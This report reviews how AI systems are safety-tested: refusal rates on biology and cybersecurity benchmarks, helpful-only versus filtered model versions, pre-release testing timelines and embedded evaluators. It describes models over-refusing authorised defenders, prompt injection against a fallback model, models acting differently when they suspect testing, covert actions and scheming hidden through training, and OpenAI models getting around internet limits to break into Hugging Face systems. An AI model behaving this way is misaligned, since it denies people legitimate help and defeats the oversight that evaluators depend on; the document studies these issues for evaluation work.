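| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 65.8% | 67.2% (May), 52.3% (July) |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 46.3% | 80.2% (May), 68.0% (July) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 7.8% | 45.5% (May), 73.5% (July) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.1% | under 30% |

Kimi K2.6 refuses more than any other model in one study and is among the permissive models in the other. Neither paper explains the difference. A reseller's filter may be the cause, since Weidener and colleagues reached some models through OpenRouter and AWS Bedrock, which sell access to many companies' models. If so, the developer's name isn't enough to identify what a tester measured.

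GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the benign prompts in *RefusalBench* but at most about 2% of the harmless ones in *BioTIER*. The prompts probably explain most of the gap, because *RefusalBench* consists of requests for detailed design work, while the harmless *BioTIER* prompts tend to be short and conceptual. Refusals also varied by task within *RefusalBench*, where the Claude models refused 10% of benign requests to predict a protein's structure and 84% of benign requests to design an enzyme.

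The July figures come from rerunning the same prompts. Almost all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals in July came from a filter at the endpoint, compared with none in May. Two comparisons made a few weeks apart could have ranked Google and OpenAI in opposite orders.

### Defenders who sound like attackers

The cybersecurity evidence comes from three older models, all from 2024, so it doesn't show how often current models refuse. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Scale AI, used 2,390 requests from a US college competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request came from an authorised defender. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

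The triggers for refusal may have changed less. Models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. The refusal rate was 43.8% for hardening a system against attack, 34.3% for analysing malware and zero for reading logs. Individual words can't fully explain the refusals, though. A classifier that saw only the attack vocabulary and any claims of authorisation predicted refusals little better than chance, while one that used the meaning of the whole request did well.

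Defenders who said they were authorised got more refusals (21.8% against 11.6%). People may be more likely to mention authorisation when they ask for something risky, so the researchers also removed those statements from refused requests, and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. If they reran only the refused requests, some of that drop is chance, because a model that refuses once may well answer the second time. However, *RefusalBench* reports a similar result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 61.7% of benign prompts when the system prompt described the user as a credentialed researcher, compared with 41.7% otherwise. Testers who say their work is an authorised evaluation may therefore get fewer answers.

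The three models' rates also depend on what counts as a refusal. The paper's overall figure of 12.2% includes open refusals, deflections and vague answers, but *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes the same 12.2% as outright refusals only.

The security group Cisco Talos considers two more recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, far less restricted than Western public endpoints. This is a practitioner's judgement rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with the biology results, in which most models with downloadable weights refused few requests.

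### Harmless questions as a substitute

Testers who can't get a version of a model without refusals usually use proxy questions. These are harmless questions that a model is likely to get right only if it also has some knowledge that could be misused. The best-known set is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark.

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) used the WMDP benchmark to measure models' knowledge separately from their refusals. They gave four models about 400 of its multiple-choice chemistry questions, which the models almost never refused to answer. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests, kept the 39 that a safety classifier rated unsafe, and measured how often each model complied.

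The models are long out of date, but the results illustrate the method well. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both got 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions right. GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with 10–15%. On the dangerous requests alone, o1 would have looked much less capable than GPT-4o, although the difference was mostly in how often they refused. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 but also got fewer of the multiple-choice questions right (55% and 45%).

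Bowen and colleagues also checked whether refusal training had been lowering the proxy scores. They made Llama models far more compliant by training them on 55 harmful requests with full answers. Llama 3.3 70B's refusals on the 39 dangerous requests fell from 64% to 21%, while its multiple-choice accuracy stayed at 66%. For that model, at least, refusals had not been lowering the proxy score.

The method works only if the filters let the proxy questions through. That was a safe assumption in March 2025, but by June 2026 Claude Fable 5's filters were stopping over a third of the ordinary science questions in GPQA Diamond. Testers now also have to report how often the filters intervene on the proxy questions.

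### What a proxy leaves out

Bowen and colleagues describe proxy accuracy as a lower bound on what a model could do without its safeguards. This holds for the knowledge in the questions, but not necessarily for the ability to use it. Picking the right answer from a list is also easier than producing it. Llama 3.1 70B got 64% of the multiple-choice questions right but 15% of the open-ended ones, and its open-ended score didn't change when further training cut its refusals from 46% to 8%. That score is uncertain, because Bowen and colleagues don't fully trust their grading of the open-ended answers, and 15% of 39 questions is only about six.

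Longer tasks require abilities that multiple-choice questions don't test. Liu and colleagues had o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model from 2025, write code for a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA. A human assistant supplied photographs of the robot's deck, told the model what each well contained, and passed back any error messages. The model usually corrected an error in one attempt, and all three experiments produced the intended DNA. It did better in the laboratory than in a simulated version of the task, apparently because it didn't always check its own code, and in the laboratory someone ran the code and reported the errors.

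Refusals also disrupt long tasks more than short ones. If a system refuses each step with an independent probability of 5%, an agent has a 36% chance of getting through twenty steps without a refusal (0.95²⁰). A proxy made of single questions would show the 5% intervention rate but not this cumulative effect.

A high proxy score can also overstate the danger. Marshall and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which novices attempted virology-related laboratory work, some with help from mid-2025 models. The trial found no statistically significant overall benefit from the models, but so many people in both groups failed to finish that it could easily have missed one.

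Testers can also build proxies for multi-step work, such as the robot task. Models rarely refused it, which allows a fair comparison between developers, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both got perfect scores, so the task can no longer separate them. Designing DNA fragments for ordinary assembly is closer to the dangerous work, and three Claude models refused more than half of the attempts at it. The closer a proxy comes to the capability that worries people, the more likely it is to trigger the same filters. When it does, testers need a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

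## What does a version with fewer safeguards show that the public one does not?

Developers make a helpful-only model during post-training, the stage that turns a program trained on raw text into an assistant. Post-training normally teaches the model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. For the helpful-only version, the developer leaves out or reduces the refusal training. Another way is to train the refusals out of a finished model, as Bowen and colleagues did to Llama models with 55 examples.

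How a model without refusals is made affects how well it can stand in for the release. A model that never went through refusal training has a different training history, so it may differ from the release in other ways too. A model whose refusals were removed by extra training started out identical to the release, but the extra training may have taught it something new. OpenAI wanted that effect when it tested gpt-oss, its downloadable model. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company trained gpt-oss adversarially to find out whether a malicious user could make it dangerously skilled in biology or cybersecurity. Anyone who downloads gpt-oss can try the same training, so the public can get a version of it without refusals.

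### An upper estimate of misuse

Testers usually base their upper estimate of misuse on a helpful-only model because safeguards can fail. Someone may find a prompt that gets around them, or steal the weights and run them without filters, and then have something close to the helpful-only model. If the helpful-only model can't do a dangerous task, an attacker gains little by getting past the safeguards. If it can, the safeguards have to prevent misuse, and testers have to check separately whether they do.

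The score of a version with fewer safeguards is an upper estimate of what an attacker would get from the product, though like any capability score it is only a lower bound on what the weights can do.

When OpenAI assessed ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, it gave a panel of specialists a helpful-only model and asked them to try biological scenarios of their own. The specialists scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. Anthropic ran a similar exercise for the 5.1 models, partly because refusals had lowered scores on its expert tests and some of its automated ones. The biology experts gave the helpful-only version a median of 2 out of 4, which means that it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Of the three chemistry experts, two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it zero.

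Helpful-only models can also test other models. In Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, an investigator model sets up situations meant to draw bad behaviour out of another model. For the 5.1 models, one of the two investigators was a helpful-only version of Mythos 5, presumably because an ordinary model would sometimes refuse to do this.

### Two versions and a switch

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists the access the institute needs for high-quality tests: the helpful-only version alongside the version the developer will release, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and a fine-tuning API. The institute also wants regular discussions with the developer's testers, who can share internal results and explain the planned safeguards.

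The two versions and the switch give four combinations, and each answers a different question.

| | Filters off | Filters on |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only version | What the model can do | What the filters stop by themselves |
| Release version | What refusal training stops by itself | What customers get |

Suppose a helpful-only model completes 80% of a set of harmful tasks with the filters off and 5% with them on, while the release version completes 10% with them off and 1% with them on. An attacker who gets the model to stop refusing still faces the filters and can complete about 5% of the tasks, while one who gets past the filters still faces the model's refusals and can complete about 10%. A tester who can only use the release version with filters on sees the 1% rate, and can't tell how much each safeguard contributes or how many tasks an attacker could complete if one of them failed.

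Fine-tuning can also check the top left-hand cell. If a model scores badly but quickly learns to score well with further training on similar tasks, the first score was probably low because of weak elicitation.

Developers grant some of the access on this list. By default, OpenAI gives outside assessors models that are public or ready for release, and it provides helpful-only models when an evaluation needs them. For GPT-5, organisations testing cybersecurity and biosafety had versions both with and without safety mitigations. Anthropic has become stricter, announcing in the system card for the 5.1 models that outside evaluations must now run with its blocking classifiers on. The announcement appears in a description of one set of security tests, and Anthropic may allow exceptions. If the rule applied to everyone, outside testers could only produce results with the classifiers on, and readers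 would have to rely on Anthropic for results with them off.

### Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on the same 66 tasks

In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. Their release was the closest thing to a public experiment on the bottom row. Anthropic ran both on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks, with the same harness and the maximum reasoning effort. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%.

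Anthropic gives standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points for these scores. Mythos 5.1 had 660 runs (ten per task) and Fable 5.1 had 990 (fifteen per task). Treating every run as an independent coin toss gives standard errors of 1.9 and 1.6 points, which fit Anthropic's range. The standard error of the difference is then √(1.9² + 1.6²), or about 2.5 points, and the 5.1-point gap is just over twice that. Two systems with the same true score would differ by at least this much about one time in 25. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from roughly 0.3 to 9.9 points.

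The coin-toss calculation overstates the noise, because both configurations faced the same tasks. A model solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, so repeated runs on those tasks vary little. Anthropic describes this pattern for a related benchmark, Terminal-Bench-Science, where a given model solves two-thirds of the tasks either at least 80% or at most 20% of the time. If Terminal-Bench 4.0 is similar, the standard error of the difference is at most about 2.2 points, and chance would produce a gap this large no more than about one time in 50. The safeguards therefore very probably lowered the score on these 66 tasks. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the results for each task and identifying the runs that a filter interrupted.

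It is less certain how far the result carries over to other tasks. A gap of 5.1 points on 66 tasks is equivalent to losing between three and four tasks completely. If the filters lowered scores mainly on a handful of tasks, the gap could easily have been 2 points or 8 on another 66 similar tasks.

The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, quotes a footnote from Anthropic's launch page that attributes the gap to tasks on which "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards" intervened. paddo argues that the benchmark contains no cybersecurity, so false alarms account for all 5.1 points. That goes a little too far, because Anthropic's description says the benchmark emphasizes computational biology, physics simulation, computer-aided design, formal proofs and graphics-chip programming, but doesn't list all 66 tasks, so it doesn't rule out cybersecurity tasks. Still, the footnote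 suggests that Anthropic itself considers those filters imprecise.

The footnote also suggests that Anthropic measured Fable 5.1 with older filters than the ones it launched. According to paddo, Anthropic says the new cyber safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests. If so, customers may have had performance above 55.8% from the first day.

The formula for blended scores gives a minimum for how often the filters intervened. The gap between the two models' scores equals the intervention rate times the difference between the score Mythos 5.1 would have had on the interrupted runs and Fable 5.1's actual score on them. That difference can't exceed 100 points, so the filters must have intervened in at least 5.1% of Fable 5.1's runs, or about 50 of the 990. The true figure is probably well above that, because Mythos 5.1 doesn't solve everything.

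The previous generation had a smaller gap on the same test, with Mythos 5 at 45% and Fable 5 at 42%. The difference between the two gaps does not establish that the filters became more obstructive between June and September. Each gap has an uncertainty of two points or more, so the two may not differ. A better model also loses more each time a filter takes a task away from it, even if the filters are triggered equally often. The set-up alone can also change a score by this much. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, Fable 5 has 44.5%, 2.5 points above Anthropic's own measurement and almost level with Mythos 5.

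Vellum, which sells tools for building AI products, pointed out that Terminal-Bench 4.0 was the only row of Anthropic's launch table to include Mythos 5.1. The gap on this test is therefore a poor guide to the gap on others. Scoring rules also vary between tests. On OSWorld and AutomationBench, which test computer use and professional tasks, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a zero whenever a safeguard intervened.

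Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next generation. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. The 5.1-point gap was measured with earlier weights and filters, so anyone with access to both current versions would need to repeat the comparison to find the gap between them.

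### Where the gap is the whole score

Removing safeguards can completely change the result of a test for dangerous abilities. Anthropic tests whether a model could run a deceptive political campaign on simulated social media, either to reduce turnout for a candidate or to inflame divisions within a country. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored close to the maximum of 32 points in both scenarios. The versions with ordinary refusal training refused to take part.

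| Test | Fewer safeguards | More safeguards | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, 5.1 models | 60.9% (filters off) | 55.8% | 5.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, 5 models | 45% (filters off) | 42% | about 3 points |
| Turnout campaign, Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 of 32 (helpful-only) | refused | whole score |
| Division campaign, Mythos 5.1 | 28.5 of 32 (helpful-only) | refused | whole score |
| Turnout campaign, Opus 5 | 23.5 of 32 (helpful-only) | refused | whole score |
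| Division campaign, Opus 5 | 26.0 of 32 (helpful-only) | refused | whole score |

The gap on Terminal-Bench comes from the filters, because the weights are identical. The gap in the campaign test comes from training, because Anthropic ran that test without its production filters. No row fills all four cells of the earlier table, and the campaign results can't show whether the filters would have stopped the helpful-only version if someone had removed the refusals.

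A tester who saw only refusals would also have missed the progress between models. All four Claude models in the campaign test refused in their ordinary form, but their helpful-only versions ranged from 18.5 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 29.5 for Mythos 5.1 in the turnout scenario.

An outside tester using the public version of Fable 5.1 would have seen no progress in cybersecurity since Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1's filters were triggered consistently across all of Anthropic's cyber capability tests, and Opus 4.8 took over. The results were almost exactly those of Opus 4.8, and Anthropic left them out of the system card. Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights without the filters, was the strongest model Anthropic had released. On ExploitBench, which divides an attack on a web browser component into 16 steps, it completed 11.8 steps on average.

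Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does. That follows for people who use the product with its filters in place, but the Mythos 5.1 results are the relevant ones for anyone who gets past them.

### What only the public system can show

Safeguards can also change a system's behaviour in unintended ways, which testers can find only by testing the complete system. Anthropic ran its behavioural audit on Fable 5.1 with filters and a fallback model, and found it slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone. The older fallback model sometimes agrees to requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. Opus 5 showed the same effect.

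Anthropic adds that the older model is less able to give dangerous help, and that at such low scores the audit mostly measures willingness to help a little. The finding is believable, but the audit didn't test the model entirely alone, because Mythos 5.1 still had every filter except the cyber ones. When one of the remaining filters fired, it blocked the answer, and no other model took over. Those blocks may explain part of Mythos 5.1's better score, since a blocked model can't misbehave. To isolate the effect of fallback, Anthropic would have to run Mythos 5.1 with no filters, or give both configurations the same filters and change only what happens after a block.

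In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. In one series of coding tests with a strong automated attacker, 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, but none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The fallback model answered the rest, about 64% of the total, so nearly nine in ten of the attempts that reached it must have succeeded. paddo concludes that the safeguard sends the riskiest-looking requests to the model least able to resist them.

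That is true of the system as tested, but Fable 5.1 might not have resisted the attacks that the fallback model received. The filters may have diverted the most effective attacks, since those may look the most like hacking. Some attacks succeeded directly against Fable 5 and Opus 5 in the same series, which makes it more likely that Fable 5.1 is itself more resistant. Running the same attacks on the same weights with the filters off would test this directly.

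The fallback model did no worse than Fable 5.1 on a separate injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Attacks succeeded in 0.06% of the runs handled by the fallback model and 0.07% of those handled by Fable 5.1. Fallback seems to do harm only when attacks are strong enough to reveal a difference in how well the two models resist them.

### Why a helpful-only score can mislead

A helpful-only model may still refuse occasionally, but a tester can roughly correct for this by counting the refusals. If the model tries a task but does badly because it was trained differently, that is harder to correct for.

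The Mythos 5.1 tests showed signs that helpful-only training may make the model a worse adviser. The experts found that the model made over-optimistic plans, presented guesses as figures, and corrected itself only when challenged. Anthropic saw some of the same faults in the ordinary version but thought they might be worse in the helpful-only one. Biology experts who had tested both generations rated Mythos 5.1 no higher than Mythos 5, and sometimes lower, even though it's the more capable model on most of Anthropic's general tests. Perhaps it is no better at this work, but if the helpful-only training made its advice worse, the intended upper estimate is too low. The difference would affect novices most, since the experts noticed that people who didn't know how to challenge the model carried its mistakes forward.

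A test can also fail to show differences when scores are close to the maximum. The campaign scores were 28.5 and 29.5 out of 32, and another Claude model simulated the people the model was trying to persuade. Anthropic therefore treats the result as inconclusive, although the score falls in the range it associates with its higher risk tier.

A helpful-only score does not measure the safeguards, which need their own tests. paddo reports that an outside team, Trajectory Labs, made 6,500 requests over 74 hours and did not get Fable 5.1 alone to write a working exploit, though it got four by also using a second model. Testing Mythos 5.1 could not have shown either result.

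The helpful-only score also does not describe anything that customers use. The name "Mythos 5.1" covers several set-ups, so a score for it needs a note of which filters were on. Anthropic switched the safeguards off for its cyber tests and left most of the filters on for the comparison with fallback. Vetted customers get Mythos 5.1 with only certain safeguards relaxed, so the cyber filters may still apply to a biologist with access.

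### The case for testing both

In March 2025, Bowen and colleagues asked developers to report results both before and after mitigations, and the 2026 results strengthen their case. The risk from a model depends on what it can do, which a helpful-only test measures, and on how often its safeguards fail, which an attack on the public system measures. A tester who can run only one of these has to guess the other result. Testers need both to measure how much performance the safeguards take away, such as the 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, or to find that a fallback has made the system easier to attack.

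Testing both versions doubles the number of runs, and testers rarely have time to spare before a launch. A helpful-only model is also dangerous to share, since anyone who steals a tester's access gets a model that will help with nearly anything. OpenAI gives this access only under strict security measures, and UK AISI restricts sensitive material to named groups of staff who need it.

For many tests, a second run on the version with fewer safeguards would add little. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 scored within half a point of each other on ordinary software problems. A tester short of time could run everything on the public version, count the safeguard interventions, and request the other version only for tests where they are common. But logs don't record every effect of the safeguards. A model trained to give safe, partial answers scores lower without any intervention being logged, so the tester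 should also run a small random sample of the tasks with no logged interventions on the version with fewer safeguards.

On any task, testers need to use the same checkpoint and the same harness for both versions. Anthropic did this on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so the gap of only five points can be attributed to the filters. Its expert biology tests used an earlier snapshot, so they could not have shown whether the filters caused a gap that small.

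## What does testing before release add?

Testing a model before release can give the developer results while it can still change or delay the launch. Testers may also get access that a public endpoint doesn't provide. The developer may share earlier checkpoints and the model's full, unfiltered chain of thought, which customers usually see only as a summary, if at all. It may also let testers see the company's internal use of the model, which often starts long before release.

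A test that starts on launch day is too late to inform the decision to launch, however much access the tester has. Developers can store checkpoints and unfiltered reasoning and share them with testers later, so studying these depends less on testing before release. After launch, an outsider with the logs can reconstruct what a model did inside the company but can no longer stop it. Some internal models are never released, so no launch-day test will cover them.

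Test results can still help after a model is released. Anthropic replaced Fable 5's hidden safeguard within days of launch, after outsiders objected. Developers can't correct downloadable weights this way, because people keep their copies. Only tests before release can affect whether the public gets a model like gpt-oss.

It is hard to establish how often early results change a decision. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study of 449 evaluation reports, Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for company responses to outside findings. They found no specific and proportionate public response, such as a new safeguard that the company credited to the finding, for 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. The study covers outside evaluations in general, not just those done before release. Companies may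 have acted on more than 14% of the findings, because the count leaves out fixes that companies didn't publicize, but there is little public evidence that they did.

### How much time testers have had

Developers often don't publish how long outsiders had to test a model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the known cases, mostly by quoting system cards and METR's reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so small errors are possible.

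| Model and launch | Outside tester | Time with the model | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Invited experts | Recruiting began in August 2022; length of access unknown | System card |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Red-teamers | About two and a half months before launch | Inferred from dates in the system card |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | METR's report |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | System card |
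| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Mostly one week | METR's report |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | System card; METR's report |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | METR's report |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | A week at most | System card |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | METR's report |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | System card |
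| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | System card |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | System card |

The first two rows aren't comparable with the rest, which weakens the summary people often give of this history as a fall from months to days. GPT-4's system card gives the month when OpenAI began recruiting experts, but we can't tell from that how long any of them had the model. The GPT-4o red-teamers saw a series of snapshots as training went on. The later rows mostly describe one specialist group testing a nearly finished model.

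In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days. The figures for o1-preview and GPT-4.5 match that report. METR had longer with o3, which came out the same month. It had 15 days according to OpenAI's system card and three weeks according to METR, which agree if OpenAI counted working days. METR's time with OpenAI's models grew between September 2024 and August 2025, but UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models had shrunk to three working days by February 2026.

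Testers had especially little time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. UK AISI received an early snapshot on 22 September 2025, and Anthropic launched the model on 29 September. Charnock and colleagues give the testing time as less than a week in one place and one week in another, and the dates are consistent with either. Anthropic acknowledged the short notice.

Since 2024, only METR's work on GPT-5 could have included the 20 business days of access that the EU's code of practice expects. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, exactly 20 business days before the launch on 7 August. However, it delivered preliminary results on 1 August and may not have had access after that.

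A tester given too little time may produce no result. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop.

### METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5

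METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 through an API before launch to learn how far the model could automate AI research and development. METR chose 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities.

A test can set an upper bound on a model's abilities only if the model fails. If a model with good tools and prompts can't do tasks of a certain difficulty, testers can infer that it probably can't do harder ones. Testing 38 tasks can be enough for this. If Mythos 5 had failed all 38, and METR treated them as a random sample, it could have said with 95% confidence that the model solves fewer than about 8% of such tasks.

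Mythos 5 generally beat an early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, a previous Anthropic model, and solved some tasks that every public model METR had evaluated had failed. Because it did so well, METR concluded that it couldn't set an upper bound without developing more hard tasks.

METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The scores alone don't support this judgment, so METR relied on other information, including observations of how the model worked. Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks. On a separate, open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and gave weight to the wrong information. These mistakes are relevant even without a numerical score, because someone running a research project for weeks must constantly decide how to measure success and which information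 matters.

METR also knew how capable earlier models were and how fast they had been improving, partly from its own Frontier Risk Report. The Mythos 5 results were consistent with roughly the next step on that trend. But the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities, so the results could also fit a model somewhat above the trend.

Anthropic then shared a small amount of extra evidence about the model's capabilities, which METR took as support for the view that the model was on trend. This evidence may have mattered a lot, since it could help distinguish an on-trend model from a stronger one when the tasks could not. METR doesn't describe the evidence in its summary, so readers can't judge how much it adds. METR wrote that a more confident assessment would require more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer.

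A tester who started with Fable 5's public endpoint on launch day would have run into its filters, and possibly its hidden safeguard, which covered a subject close to METR's own. METR avoided these obstacles by testing Mythos 5, which Anthropic could also have offered after launch. The timing itself gave METR a chance to inform the launch, but METR doesn't say in its summary whether Anthropic decided anything differently as a result.

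### When the checkpoint isn't the released model

A pre-release score describes the checkpoint the tester had. METR had an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5. Later training can make the released model more capable than the early score indicates, and can introduce behaviours that were absent during the early test.

The mismatch also affects comparisons between model generations. METR compared Mythos 5 with an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, so some of the improvement it saw may have happened between that checkpoint and the final Mythos Preview.

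Testers can check for such changes by rerunning some tasks on the released model. Suppose they rerun 200 tasks and the two versions get different results on 20, with the released version doing better on 15 of those. The released version then scores 5 percentage points higher, with a standard error of about 2.2 points, so this sample is just about large enough to detect a 5-point shift. Testers need the same access for both runs, because otherwise a response blocked by a filter could be mistaken for a change in the model.

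### Models that suspect a test

Even the right checkpoint may behave differently for testers than for customers. Models increasingly suspect they are being tested. Based on pre-release testing, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can change its behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. When they removed its thoughts about being evaluated, the rate of covert actions, in which the model secretly worked against its instructions, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such thoughts in another set of cases, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. In the first set, a tester who left the reasoning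 unedited would have measured just over half the rate found after the thoughts were removed.

This problem also affects tests at a public endpoint, where a model may recognise a benchmark just as easily. Testers who can read the unfiltered reasoning can at least count how often the model mentions a test. They can also use it to tell whether a wrong answer came from a lack of ability, a refusal or a deliberate attempt to do badly.

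However, models don't write down everything that influences them. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's activations and found signs of unspoken suspicion at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for suspicion the model put into words. The 6.5% is an estimate, because the tools that translate activations into concepts can make mistakes. Still, a tester who could only read the reasoning would probably have missed most of these cases.

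Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to have access to activations, fine-tuning and versions with fewer safeguards. It also wants them to have any tool that the developer's own testers use to suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested. When Anthropic used such a tool to damp the activations linked to this suspicion in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. The request for equal access is reasonable, because outside evaluators need the tool to check results that the developer got with it.

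### Apollo's case for starting earlier

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint come too late, even with better access to it. Some of the most serious risks arise while a company uses an unreleased model internally, for example if the model tampers with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on how well the company monitors its models and how it responds to warning signs, which a tester who receives only the model can't assess.

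Apollo's main example is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access during internal testing. They then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Pre-release tests of a finished model couldn't have prevented this, because it happened earlier in development. UK AISI has less of a stake in the matter, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also describes risks as now emerging during development.

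The argument also applies to what testers can learn about a model's training from the finished model. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a scheming model, one that covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, can escape detection in the final checkpoint only if two conditions hold. The model must be good at choosing when to misbehave, so that it does nothing alarming while people are watching, and its reasoning must be too obscure for testers to predict what it would do in other circumstances.

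Training could produce both conditions. Suppose a half-trained model writes openly that it is behaving well only to avoid correction. The developer notices and adds training examples with nicer-sounding reasoning. Each fix may be sensible, but many rounds of them may teach the model to write acceptable reasoning without changing its goals. A tester who sees only the final model finds nothing wrong, whereas one who tested the intermediate checkpoints could have read the earlier reasoning that revealed its goal.

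Apollo proposes that evaluators look for this by testing intermediate checkpoints, inspecting the training data, or reviewing a record of what the developer changed during training and why. These reviews could happen during training, so they needn't delay a launch as tests of the final model do. But Apollo suggests separating them from the release schedule at first, so the early reviews might not affect a launch.

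The case depends on whether scheming is easier to see during training than afterwards. Apollo thinks this is likely but says it is very uncertain, and it acknowledges that nobody has yet seen a schemer emerge in real use. Apollo also has an interest in the outcome, because it plans to do such assessments itself.

### Evaluators inside the company

There is some direct evidence that outsiders can find problems when they work inside a developer. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking a subset of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first assessment of its kind and reports that the employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic's customers never use those monitors, so a tester with only public API access couldn't have found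 the same weaknesses.

Working inside the company doesn't guarantee good access, though. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026 investigating the Hugging Face incident. They couldn't query the model involved, so in that respect they had less access than an ordinary customer. They also couldn't directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

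In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a research group) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internals of models). A six-person team will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. METR will study OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. METR will be able to sample the run's checkpoints and read the monitoring records.

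The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but argues they fall short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the programme as much more restrictive than promised. That criticism seems fair, since OpenAI decides what access each assessment needs. Still, Apollo's four months is far longer than METR or UK AISI had for any model in the table, and its work covers training and internal use as well as the finished model.

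### Access is not evidence

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), an article from the American think tank Brookings, states the main objection to relying on these arrangements in its title. It covers how to ensure that the results are useful once companies have given evaluators access.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, supports this worry in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standard safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but their training may simply have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Even an evaluator with an employee's access might therefore not know what to look for.

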